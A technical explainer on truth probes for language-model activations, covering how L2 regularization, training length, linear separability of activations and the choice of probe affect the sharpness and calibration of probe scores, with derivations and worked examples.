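# How regularization and the choice of probe affect the confidence of truth-probe scores

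## What a truth probe's score is and what makes it sharp

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether a statement is true or an answer correct. Researchers use such probes to catch errors and falsehoods in the model's text, and some read the score as a measure of what the model believes. Two probes on the same model can classify every input the same way but differ widely in how confident their scores look. That confidence depends partly on the language model and partly on how heavily the researchers penalized large weights, when they stopped training the probe, and which kind of classifier they chose.

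### From a statement to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list then passes through a long chain of computations called layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The list for one token at one layer is an activation, a vector h of d numbers. d ranged from 2,304 to 4,096 in the four models, all fairly small by current standards, that Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*.

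The probe receives only the activation, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Probe builders usually take the activation at the last token, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation at an earlier token could not reflect the whole statement.

Training a probe requires activations with known labels. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran 1,496 statements about the locations of cities through LLaMA-13B and recorded the layer 13 activation over each statement's closing full stop. They labeled true statements 1 and false ones, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", 0. They trained on 80% of these labeled activations and tested on the other 20%. Mishra and colleagues paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and with one wrong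 answer, then trained on the 800 activations from 400 of the questions. They kept both versions of a question on the same side of the split, so no test question also appeared in the training data. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), the label records whether the language model's own answer matched a reference solution.

A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per entry of the activation, and a single number b, the offset. It computes

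z = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and then score = σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. The raw output z is the logit. It equals the log-odds of the score, ln(score/(1 − score)), so one can always go back from score to logit. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88, 5 gives 0.993 and 7 gives 0.999. Negative logits mirror these values below 0.5.

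### Direction and scale

Any weight vector is a length times a direction. Write w = ‖w‖u, where u has length 1, and set t = −b/‖w‖. The logit becomes

z = ‖w‖ (u·h − t).

The bracket is the signed distance of the activation from the probe's boundary, the flat surface on which the score is exactly 0.5. Its sign decides whether the probe classes the statement as true or false, and it depends only on u and t. The length ‖w‖ converts distance into logits and so fixes how far the score lies from 0.5. (The offset has to grow in step with w for the boundary to stay put. Lengthening w alone would shift it.)

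Suppose a probe scores six statements, three of them true, and somebody then multiplies w and b by 5.

| Label | Logit | Score | Logit × 5 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1.0 | 0.73 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| true | 0.4 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| false | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| true | −0.2 | 0.45 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| false | −0.6 | 0.35 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| false | −1.0 | 0.27 | −5.0 | 0.01 |

No logit has changed sign, so accuracy at the 0.5 threshold is still four out of six. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores above a randomly drawn false one. It depends only on the statements' ranking, which hasn't changed, so it is still 0.89 (eight of the nine possible pairs). But the top score has risen from 0.73 to 0.99.

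An accuracy or an AUROC therefore doesn't show how extreme a truth probe's scores were. Much of the literature doesn't need that information. The online report *How well do truth probes generalise?* covers roughly 25,000 probe evaluations, and for most datasets it only checks whether the correct statement in a group outranks the incorrect ones. The scores still have a scale, and the training recipe affects it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, the recipe is 1,000 training steps with a weight decay of 0.1, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. A different number of steps or a different decay would in general give a different ‖w‖, even if the direction hardly changed. A flat boundary can almost always divide 800 activations of 2,304 or more numbers each without error, and on training data that can be divided this way, an unpenalized logistic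 probe has no finite best ‖w‖.

The length of w alone does not determine how sharp the scores are, because it depends on the scale of the activations. Halving every activation and doubling w leaves the scores unchanged. Sharpness depends on ‖w‖ multiplied by the typical distance of the activations from the boundary, which can differ between language models. If true and false statements lie far apart along u in one model and close together in another, the same ‖w‖ yields larger logits in the first.

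### Sharp scores and overconfident scores

Sharpness is how close a probe's scores are to 0 or 1. It depends only on the scores, while calibration also depends on the labels. A probe is calibrated if 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other score. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) made this distinction for forecasts in general in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. They consider the best forecaster to be the sharpest of the calibrated ones.

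A probe is overconfident where its scores are further from 0.5 than the observed frequency of true statements, and underconfident where they are closer. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 0.9 for cases of which only 80% are positive, so it is overconfident by 0.1 at that level. Likewise, a score of 0.1 is overconfident if 20% of the statements that receive it are true.

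Sharp scores need not be overconfident. If a probe is right 99% of the time, its scores should be near 0 and 1, and scores near 0.7 would be badly underconfident. A probe's confidence in a classification is the larger of its score and 1 − score. If the probe is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, because a fraction c of the classifications made with confidence c are correct. *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports that probes trained on the simple true/false datasets of Marks and Tegmark exceed 97% accuracy on held-out statements of the same kind, so very sharp scores are appropriate there. The probes of Mishra and colleagues classified only 64% to 74% of held-out answers correctly in the style they were trained on, so they could not be calibrated if their scores clustered near 0 and 1.

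### Measuring calibration

The usual way to check calibration is to sort held-out statements by score and compare each group's average score with its share of true statements. Here is an invented probe that gives only four different scores to 500 statements, half of them true:

| Score | Statements | True among them | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 160 | 140 | 0.875 | 0.105 |
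| 0.80 | 90 | 60 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| 0.20 | 90 | 30 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 0.02 | 160 | 20 | 0.125 | 0.105 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of statements in each group: 0.64 × 0.105 + 0.36 × 0.133 ≈ 0.115. The probe's average confidence (91.5%) exceeds its accuracy (80%) by the same 0.115 because the probe is overconfident in both groups.

Real scores take many values, so the ECE depends on how one groups them. Mishra and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* uses deciles, ten groups with equally many cases, for its calibration plot. The choice matters for a very sharp probe because nearly all its scores fall into the two outermost equal-width bins. Sample size also matters. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a guide for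 medical prediction models, cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. Held-out sets for truth probes are often smaller. The one in the medical study, for example, has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

The ECE does not tell overconfidence from underconfidence, because it discards the sign of each gap. The calibration slope keeps it. One fits the line

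log-odds of the observed outcome = α + β × (the probe's logit)

to held-out data, in the form given in *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, and β is the slope. Van Calster and colleagues put its target at 1, with a value below 1 meaning that the scores are too extreme and a value above 1 that they are too moderate. In the table, a score of 0.98 has a logit of 3.89, while the observed 0.875 has log-odds of 1.95. For 0.80 the two figures are 1.39 and 0.69. Every logit is twice too large, so the slope is 0.5 and halving w and b would calibrate this probe perfectly. In the opposite case, a probe that scores 0.7 where 99% of statements are true needs its logit multiplied by about 5.4.

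The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probe's score and the label, so lower is better. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that people minimize their expected penalty only by reporting their actual degree of belief. Someone who believes a statement to degree q and reports x expects a penalty of q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x². The derivative with respect to x is 2(x − q), so the penalty is smallest at x = q. The probe in the table has a Brier score of 0.163, and halving its logits lowers it to 0.150. The remaining error comes from groups of true and false statements that receive the same score, and no rescaling that leaves these groups unchanged can remove it.

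ECE and Brier score can disagree about which setting is best. A probe that gave all 500 statements a score of 0.5 would be useless, which its Brier score of 0.25 would show but its ECE of zero would not. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a milder disagreement, for a language model's stated probabilities rather than a probe's. Among four sampling temperatures (settings for the randomness of the model's output), ECE was lowest at 1.6 and Brier score was lowest at 1.2.

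Direction and scale, which separate so cleanly for accuracy, become entangled once calibration is at stake. Bai and colleagues derive a formula for the case where activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*. If θ is the angle between the fitted w and w*, the share of true statements among those with logit z is the average of

σ( (‖w*‖/‖w‖) cos θ · z + ‖w*‖ sin θ · Z )

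over a standard normal random number Z. When the direction is exactly right, θ is 0 and the expression shrinks to σ(z‖w*‖/‖w‖). A weight vector of twice the right length then has a calibration slope of 0.5, as in the table. When the direction is off, cos θ falls below 1 and averaging over Z pulls the frequency further towards 0.5, so even a w of exactly the true length is overconfident. A probe with a worse direction deserves a shorter weight vector.

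### Four families of probe

Logistic regression finds the w and b that make the training labels most probable, usually with an L2 penalty of λ times the squared length of w. Many papers report the penalty's strength as C, the inverse of λ used in the software library scikit-learn, so a small C means a strong penalty.

The direction of a mass-mean probe, or difference-of-means probe, is the average activation of true items minus the average activation of false ones. Finding it requires no search. Mishra and colleagues put the probe's boundary halfway between the two averages.

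A linear discriminant (LDA) probe starts from the same difference and multiplies it by the inverse of the within-class covariance, a matrix describing how activations vary among statements with the same label. This tilts the boundary to account for other features that overlap with truth. Marks and Tegmark call this overlap interference.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between the activation and the logit, so its decision boundary can curve. Mishra and colleagues use one with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

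### Scores as degrees of belief

Two probes that share a direction and a decision boundary can read the same activation from the same language model and give a statement scores of 0.6 and 0.999. The corresponding logits are 0.41 and 6.91, and the probes differ only in that the second has a weight vector 17 times as long. They have the same accuracy and the same AUROC. But a reader who interprets the score as the model's degree of belief will conclude from the first probe that the model is nearly undecided and from the second that it is almost certain.

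Mishra and colleagues report that, on a question about p-values, their probe on Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. After Platt scaling, which refits the slope and offset of the logits on held-out data, the scores were 0.795 and 0.249. Rescaling made the scores less extreme, but the probe still ranked the wrong answer first.

Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, and two of them bear on scale when the beliefs come in degrees. One is accuracy, which they would measure with a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. The other is coherence, which means that the scores should satisfy the laws of probability. A negation test cannot determine the scale, because if a statement and its negation have logits z and −z, their scores sum to 1 whatever the length of w. A test with mutually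 exclusive alternatives is more demanding. For example, three answers of which exactly one is correct might each score 1/3, which is coherent, but multiplying the logits by 5 lowers each score to 0.03, so they total 0.09 instead of 1.

Calibration removes the arbitrary scale by fitting the scores to the labels, so a calibrated 0.8 means that about 80% of statements with that score are true. It does not tie the score to anything the model holds. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, calibrate their probes before using the outputs as probabilities because raw scores cannot be read that way. They treat the calibrated scores as estimates of the model's support for a statement, without equating them with a credence inside the model.

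## Proof that separable activations drive an unpenalized logistic probe towards 0 and 1

When the training activations are linearly separable, an unpenalized logistic regression has no best w and b, because for any candidate there is a longer weight vector that fits the labels better. The scale of the scores then depends on when the fitting procedure stops.

### No finite weight vector fits best

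Let y be +1 for a true item and −1 for a false one. The item's margin is m = y·z, which is positive when the probe classifies the item correctly. The probe gives the correct label a probability of σ(m), and the logistic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Maximizing the probability of the labels means minimizing the sum of these losses. Each loss is positive and decreases as the margin grows.

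Suppose w and b separate the training data, so that every margin is positive. Replacing them with 2w and 2b doubles every margin and so lowers every loss. For example, the loss is 0.313 at a margin of 1, 0.127 at a margin of 2, and 0.018 at a margin of 4. So no separating weight vector can be the best one. A vector that fails to separate the data can't be the best either, because it leaves at least one item with a margin of zero or less. That item alone has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and a long enough separating vector brings the loss of the whole training set below that. Scaling up w and b therefore brings the total loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite w and b minimize it.

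The best-fitting weights are called the maximum-likelihood estimate, and Albert and Anderson worked out in 1984 when it exists. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates their theorem that the estimate exists only if the data overlap, meaning that every possible boundary puts at least one item strictly on the right side and at least one strictly on the wrong side. The estimate also doesn't exist under quasi-complete separation, an intermediate case where some boundary has no item on its wrong side but a few exactly on it. That case hardly matters for probes, because it is unlikely with truly continuous inputs, according to SAS's software manual page *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*.

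### How the weights grow during training

Gradient descent changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows why the weights never converge to finite values when the data are separable. From any finite w, a small move along a vector that separates the items raises every margin and lowers every loss, so the gradient is never zero. But gradient descent with small enough steps always brings the gradient towards zero. On separable data, this can only happen if every margin goes to infinity, which takes the score of every true training item to 1 and of every false one to 0.

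The smallest possible example shows the pace. Let the activations be single numbers, with h = +1 labeled true and h = −1 labeled false. By symmetry the offset stays at zero. Both items have margin w, so the average loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w).

Multiplying out gives (1 + e^w) dw = dt, and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

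w + e^w = t + 1.

| Training time t | Weight w | Score of the true item | Score of the false item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

For ordinary gradient descent, t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, so t = 100 corresponds to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The probe classifies both items correctly from the first step onwards, and further training only raises its confidence. Once e^w is much larger than w, the solution is close to w = ln t. Each tenfold increase in training time then adds about 2.3 to the logit, which moves a score of 0.99 to about 0.999.

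The scale of the activations also affects the probe's confidence. If the two items lie at +a and −a, the same calculation gives m + e^m = a²t + 1 for their margin m. Making the activations ten times as large therefore has the same effect as training a hundred times as long, which in the late stages adds about 4.6 to the size of the logits. Two language models whose activations differ only in scale would give probes with different confidence after the same number of steps.

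Soudry and colleagues prove that the logarithm holds for every separable dataset. Their theorem says that

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training item a margin of at least 1, and the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training items. If that distance is γ, then ŵ has length 1/γ, so ‖w‖ grows roughly as (ln t)/γ. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) states the same limiting direction for gradient flow.

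Both results hold because an item with a large margin m contributes a term of size about e^(−m) to the gradient, so an item moves the weights less as the probe becomes more confident about it. A margin that grows at a rate of e^(−m) increases as ln t. Because e^(−m) is by far the largest for the items nearest the boundary, those items alone eventually determine the direction of the weights.

For almost every dataset, the direction of w converges slowly, with its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinking in proportion to 1/ln t, while the training loss shrinks as 1/t. Halving the distance can therefore require squaring the training time, which also doubles the length of w. Training longer to get a slightly better boundary thus also pushes the scores much closer to 0 and 1.

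If the probe has an offset b, the theorem applies to activations extended by a constant entry of 1, and the limiting boundary minimizes ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖² alone. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, does not necessarily approach the maximum-margin direction, and in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues it had not done so after two million passes over the data. The weights still diverge under Adam, as under any method that brings the loss towards zero, because every margin must then go to infinity, and with fixed activations that requires the weights to grow without bound.

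*Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) covers datasets that are only partly separable. It shows that each dataset divides in exactly one way into items that can be separated and items that cannot. In the directions that affect the inseparable items, the weights settle at finite values. In the remaining directions, the weights grow as ln t and converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution for the separable items.

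### What the growth does to new items

The probe's growing confidence is justified on the training data, because it classifies every item correctly, but usually not on new data. In the two-point example, a false statement that was not used in training and has activation +0.5 gets a logit of w/2, so the probe scores it 0.91 at t = 100 and 0.990 at t = 10,000. Over the same period, its logistic loss rises from 2.4 to 4.6, while the average training loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

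Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one item in a validation set, the logistic loss on that set eventually rises at least in proportion to ln t. They observed the same pattern in an image classifier with many layers, which makes the result relevant to MLP probes too. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of the classifier's last-layer weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5 and its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because it became more confident about the images it still got wrong. The best time to stop training can therefore differ for accuracy and calibration, which is the subject of the theory of early stopping.

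### When training activations are separable

Separation is certain whenever the n training activations are linearly independent, which requires n to be no larger than d. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, give a short proof. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix X and the labels, coded ±1, in a vector y. The weight vector

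w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

then satisfies Xw = y exactly, so every item has a margin of 1. Nothing in this argument uses the meaning of the labels. Someone could shuffle them, or replace "true" with "contains an even number of letters", and the data would still be separable. The 800 training activations of Mishra and colleagues are well inside this range.

When n exceeds d, the activations may not be separable. In 1965, Cover derived the probability that they are when labels are assigned by fair coin flips. If no d of the activations are linearly dependent, the probability that some boundary through the origin separates the two classes equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. (Allowing an offset replaces d with d + 1.) This probability is 1 for n up to d and one half at n = 2d. In high dimensions, it falls sharply around n = 2d. With d = 2,304, for example, 4,000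 activations with coin-flip labels are almost certain to be separable, because 3,999 tosses give about 2,000 heads, well below the limit of 2,303. With 5,000 activations, the probability is below one in ten million.

Real labels are not coin flips, and a real signal makes separation easier. Candès and Sur compute the threshold for activations with a Gaussian distribution and labels that follow a logistic model. As n and d grow together, the maximum-likelihood estimate almost surely fails to exist if d/n is above the threshold and almost surely exists if d/n is below it. With true and false items equally common, the threshold is

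h(s) = min over a of E[ (aV − Z)₊² ].

Here s is the standard deviation of the true logit and measures signal strength. V is the product of a standard normal X and a label that is +1 with probability σ(sX) and −1 otherwise. Z is an independent standard normal, and the subscript + sets negative values to zero. When s = 0, aV − Z is symmetric around zero, so the expectation is ½(a² + 1), and its minimum of ½ reproduces Cover's result. As s grows, V approaches the absolute value of X. A large negative a then makes the expectation arbitrarily small, so the threshold falls to zero. Avoiding separation therefore takes more training items when the activations encode truth more strongly.

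Unequal classes also lower the threshold. With 90% of items labelled true and no signal, the threshold is 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 items, Candès and Sur found that the estimate existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none with d/n above 0.28.

Correlations between the entries of an activation don't change this result, because an invertible linear transformation turns any separating boundary into another one. Standardizing the activations doesn't help for the same reason. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the threshold from Gaussian inputs to elliptical ones, which can have heavier tails, and to other models of binary labels. Language-model activations may not be elliptical, so the exact values are only a guide. By this estimate, a probe on activations of 4,096 numbers would need more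 than about 8,200 training items to avoid separation if the labels were pure noise, and even more if the activations partly predicted the labels.

Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, cover the non-separable case for finite samples. Their labels come from a Gaussian noise model. When the noise is low, its level is roughly proportional to the share of labels that contradict the true direction. They show that separation becomes unlikely once this level exceeds some constant times (d ln n)/n. Below that threshold, the fitted weight vector has a length of at least order n/(d ln n), however low the noise is. So data that are barely non-separable can still produce a very long, though finite, weight vector.

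### Separable samples from overlapping populations

A separable training set does not show that true and false statements are separable in general. The training set is a finite sample, and in a space with enough dimensions a flat boundary can pass between any two groups of points. With coin-flip labels on 800 activations, as in the earlier example, an unpenalized probe reaches 100% accuracy on its training data. Continued training also moves its scores on new activations towards 0 and 1, because their logits grow with ‖w‖, but its accuracy on them stays at 0.5. Its average confidence approaches 1, so its expected calibration error approaches 0.5, the worst possible value for a probe that performs at chance.

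Wu and colleagues study the less extreme case in which the labels contain both signal and a fixed amount of noise. The populations therefore overlap, but the training data are almost surely separable because the activations have at least as many effective dimensions as there are items. When gradient descent is run to convergence, the probe's logistic loss on new data is unbounded and its calibration error does not go to zero. Bai and colleagues describe the resulting probe as nearly a step function, which is clearly overconfident unless the activation almost completely determines the label.

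The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues were not accurate enough to justify scores near 0 and 1. An unpenalized logistic probe trained for long enough on the same activations would give nearly every held-out answer an extreme score and, at the reported accuracy, would be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

### A direct test on language-model activations

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often real activations are separable. They used six two-class datasets and 28 layers per dataset, for a total of 168 cases. In each case they standardized the training activations and fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits a boundary with a wide margin. They tried three settings that penalize training errors heavily, and counted the case as separable if at least one fit made no training errors. This happened in 152 cases (90.5%).

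The table lists these counts beside the held-out accuracy of the paper's main method, a logistic probe with a tuned L2 penalty. Each range covers six language models, at the layer with the best validation accuracy.

| Dataset | Separable layers, of 28 | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cities (true and false statements) | 26 | 98.8–99.9% |
| CounterFact (factual claims) | 22 | 80.0–90.9% |
| Common (everyday claims) | 24 | 71.6–74.6% |
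| STSA (sentiment) | 26 | 93.2–94.8% |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 28 | 89.6–96.5% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 26 | 74.1–79.0% |

Separability of the training data is weak evidence of accuracy on new items. The Cities and HateXplain sets have the same count, but the probe is almost always right on Cities and wrong on more than a fifth of held-out items in HateXplain. An unpenalized probe would move towards equally extreme scores on both.

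Gao and colleagues caution that the solver gave convergence warnings in a nontrivial fraction of runs, and they treat the test as diagnostic rather than definitive. The warnings cast more doubt on the 16 negative results than on the 152 positive ones, because a solver that stops early can miss a boundary that exists, but any boundary with no training error proves separability. As a second check, they trained a perceptron, a simpler algorithm that corrects the weights after each mistake. It reached zero training error within 2,000 passes over the data in 144 cases, including 25 of the 28 Cities layers. A perceptron eventually finds a separating boundary if one exists, but it can need more than 2,000 passes when the margin is narrow.

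### Why software still returns finite weights

A researcher who fits a logistic probe to separable activations nevertheless gets a finite w, usually without any sign of a problem. Some programs check for separation, some stop when progress slows or they reach a step limit, and some add a penalty by default.

UCLA OARC's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression*, a university help page, fits the same eight separable observations, with two input variables, in older versions of four statistics packages, with different results. Stata reports that the first variable predicts the outcome perfectly and stops. SPSS stops at iteration 20 and gives no estimates. SAS warns that the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist, but still prints the weights from its last iteration, including 4.49 for the first variable. R gives 15.29 for that weight after 24 iterations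 and warns only that some fitted probabilities are numerically 0 or 1.

The SAS and R fits both classify all eight observations correctly, but the SAS weights give a score of 0.9986 for the positive observation nearest the boundary, while the R weights give a score that differs from 1 by about one part in ten billion. The scores differ because the two programs use different stopping rules. According to SAS, its procedure starts checking after the eighth iteration whether the model predicts every observation correctly, and stops once it does.

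A numerical tolerance can fix the scale in the same way, and so determine how confident the probe appears. In the two-point example, the gradient has size 1 − σ(w), which is the gap between the true item's score and 1. If the solver stops as soon as the gradient falls to 0.01, the score is therefore 0.99, and with a tolerance of 0.0001 it is 0.9999.

Researchers often fit truth probes with scikit-learn. Its documentation for *LogisticRegression* lists a default tolerance of 0.0001 and a limit of 100 iterations. The default also applies an L2 penalty with C = 1, so many probes described simply as logistic regression are penalized. An unpenalized fit requires setting C to infinity. In the two-point example, the default penalty gives the loss a minimum at a finite weight, w ≈ 0.67, where the true item scores only 0.66.

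## Exact theory of how the L2 penalty turns overconfidence into underconfidence

An L2 penalty adds a cost for long weight vectors to the training loss. The probe then minimizes

average logistic loss + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The sum of the average loss and the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² has a finite minimum even when the training data are separable. Setting w to zero and choosing a suitable offset makes the sum at most ln 2. Any w whose penalty alone exceeds ln 2 gives a larger sum, so the best w has length at most √(2 ln 2/λ), which is 11.8 for λ = 0.01. Gao and colleagues note that the training data must contain both true and false items. Otherwise the offset, which most implementations leave unpenalized, would grow without limit.

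If the offset b is not penalized, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero at the minimum, so the average score on the training items equals the share of true items for every value of λ. A strong penalty therefore pulls scores towards that share, which is 0.5 only if the classes are balanced.

### The two-point example with a penalty

In the earlier example with one true item at +1 and one false item at −1, the penalized loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w². Setting its derivative to zero gives

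λw(1 + e^w) = 1.

| λ | Weight w | Score of the true item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 0.9993 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

All six probes classify both items correctly. When the penalty is weak, cutting λ tenfold adds nearly 2 to the logit. When the penalty is strong, e^w is close to 1 and w is close to 1/(2λ), so increasing λ tenfold divides the logit by about ten.

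The λ that gives calibrated scores depends on how many future items are true. If 84% of new items with activation +1 are true, λ = 0.1 gives them a calibrated score, λ = 0.001 an overconfident one and λ = 1 an underconfident one. Two training items contain almost no information about that percentage, so λ has to be chosen another way, such as with a validation set or by using a default setting.

The strong end of the table generalizes to any training set. When all logits are close to the log-odds of the base rate π (the share of true items), the minimum lies near

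w = (π(1 − π)/λ) × (mean true activation − mean false activation).

A very heavily penalized logistic probe thus has the direction of a mass-mean probe, and λ sets its length.

### Overconfidence when the data are not separable

Without a penalty, separable data give infinitely long weights. Bai and colleagues prove that having enough training items to prevent separation reduces the probe's overconfidence but does not eliminate it. They take the most favorable case for logistic regression, with standard Gaussian activations, labels that follow a logistic model, and many more items (n) than dimensions (d). As n and d grow together with d/n fixed at a small value, the unpenalized probe is overconfident at every score between 0.5 and 1 (and, by symmetry, between 0 and 0.5). The overconfidence at score p is approximately C_p × d/n, where C_p is a positive constant that depends on p and on the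 length of the true weight vector w*.

In classical statistics, d stays fixed while n grows, so the calibration error at a given score is about as likely to be positive as negative, and it shrinks as 1/√n. The systematic bias towards overconfidence appears when d is a non-negligible fraction of n.

According to the calibration formula given earlier, a probe is overconfident when w is too long or points in the wrong direction. An unpenalized fit has both problems. Its w is roughly the true vector w*, slightly stretched, plus a small random error in each of the other d − 1 directions. The squares of these errors add up, so together the errors make w too long and turn it away from w*.

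Suppose that ‖w*‖ = 1, a signal so weak that even a perfect probe would be only about 67% accurate, and that there are 100 training items per dimension. To first order in d/n, the fitted vector is 3.4% too long and points 12 degrees away from w*. Of the statements that the fitted probe scores at 0.9, about 88.7% are true. Excess length alone would have lowered the share from 90% to 89.3%, and misalignment alone would have lowered it to 89.4%, so the two causes contribute about equally.

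An overconfidence of 1.3 percentage points is harmless, but few truth probes have 100 training items per dimension. Activations with 4,096 entries would require about 410,000 labeled statements. Bai and colleagues also ran simulations with d = 100 and d/n between 0.01 and 0.25. The fitted probes were overconfident at every ratio, and their overconfidence grew with the ratio. The theoretical curves nearly matched the simulated ones.

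They found the same bias outside the Gaussian model, in a multi-class logistic regression on 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 features each. The regression was overconfident on the real labels and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, so the overconfidence did not require a mismatch between model and labels. It does depend on the shape of the sigmoid. The proof relies on the logistic curve flattening above zero, and with a curve built to steepen first, they produced slight underconfidence for scores between 0.50 and 0.51.

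These results are for unpenalized probes. Bai and colleagues remark that an L2 penalty generally reduces the calibration error in their model, provided it shortens w without turning it too far from w*. They add that the best penalty for accuracy may differ from the best penalty for calibration.

### A calibration formula for penalized probes

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) add the L2 penalty to this kind of analysis in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*. Their activations are again Gaussian, scaled so that w*·h has variance 1. An item is true if w*·h plus random noise of standard deviation τ is positive (a probit model). They derive the exact length and direction of the fitted w for any λ, in the limit where n and d go to infinity at a fixed ratio.

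Let θ be the angle between w and w*, L the length of w divided by that of w*, and z the logit of a score. In this notation, their formula for the share of true items among those with that score is

Φ( cos θ · z / (L √(sin²θ + τ²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The numerator divided by L is the best estimate of w*·h that one can make from the probe's logit. The term sin²θ is the variance of the part of w*·h that the probe misses because it points the wrong way, and τ² is the noise in the labels themselves.

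The logistic curve σ(x) is close to Φ(x/1.7), so the calibration slope is approximately

1.7 cos θ / (L √(sin²θ + τ²)).

Setting the slope to 1 gives the length that a probe should have. For τ = 0.5, where the best possible accuracy is about 85%, the values are:

| Angle between w and w* | Calibrated length L |
|---|---|
| 0° | 3.4 |
| 30° | 2.1 |
| 45° | 1.4 |
| 60° | 0.85 |

A length of 3.4 is right for a perfectly aligned probe because the noise of 0.5 is small relative to the signal, which makes the log-odds large. The table gives no single λ because λ affects both the angle and the length, in ways that depend on n/d and τ.

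The formula shows why a growing penalty must turn overconfidence into underconfidence. When λ is close to zero, Clarté and colleagues find overconfidence on average. As λ goes to infinity, L goes to zero and the angle approaches that of the difference of class means. The argument of Φ then grows without bound for any fixed positive z, so almost every item that still gets a score of, say, 0.75 is true, and the probe is underconfident. Since the share of true items among those scored 0.75 changes continuously with λ, some penalty in between makes the probe exactly calibrated at that score. Their computed score distributions for different penalties show the same shift.

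In the unpenalized limit, overconfidence is worst when the training data are separable. With τ = 2, which means very noisy labels, this happens below about 2.4 training items per dimension. Only half of the items with a score of 0.75 are then true, because w is so long that only activations almost exactly on the boundary get such a moderate score, and items on the boundary are true half the time. Nearly all items lie farther from the boundary and score close to 0 or 1.

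With much more data, the overconfidence at 0.75 levels off at about 0.0011. Clarté and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the probit model that generates the labels and the logistic model they fit. They expect real data to contain some such mismatch, so the decay to zero that Bai and colleagues proved for matching models should be the exception.

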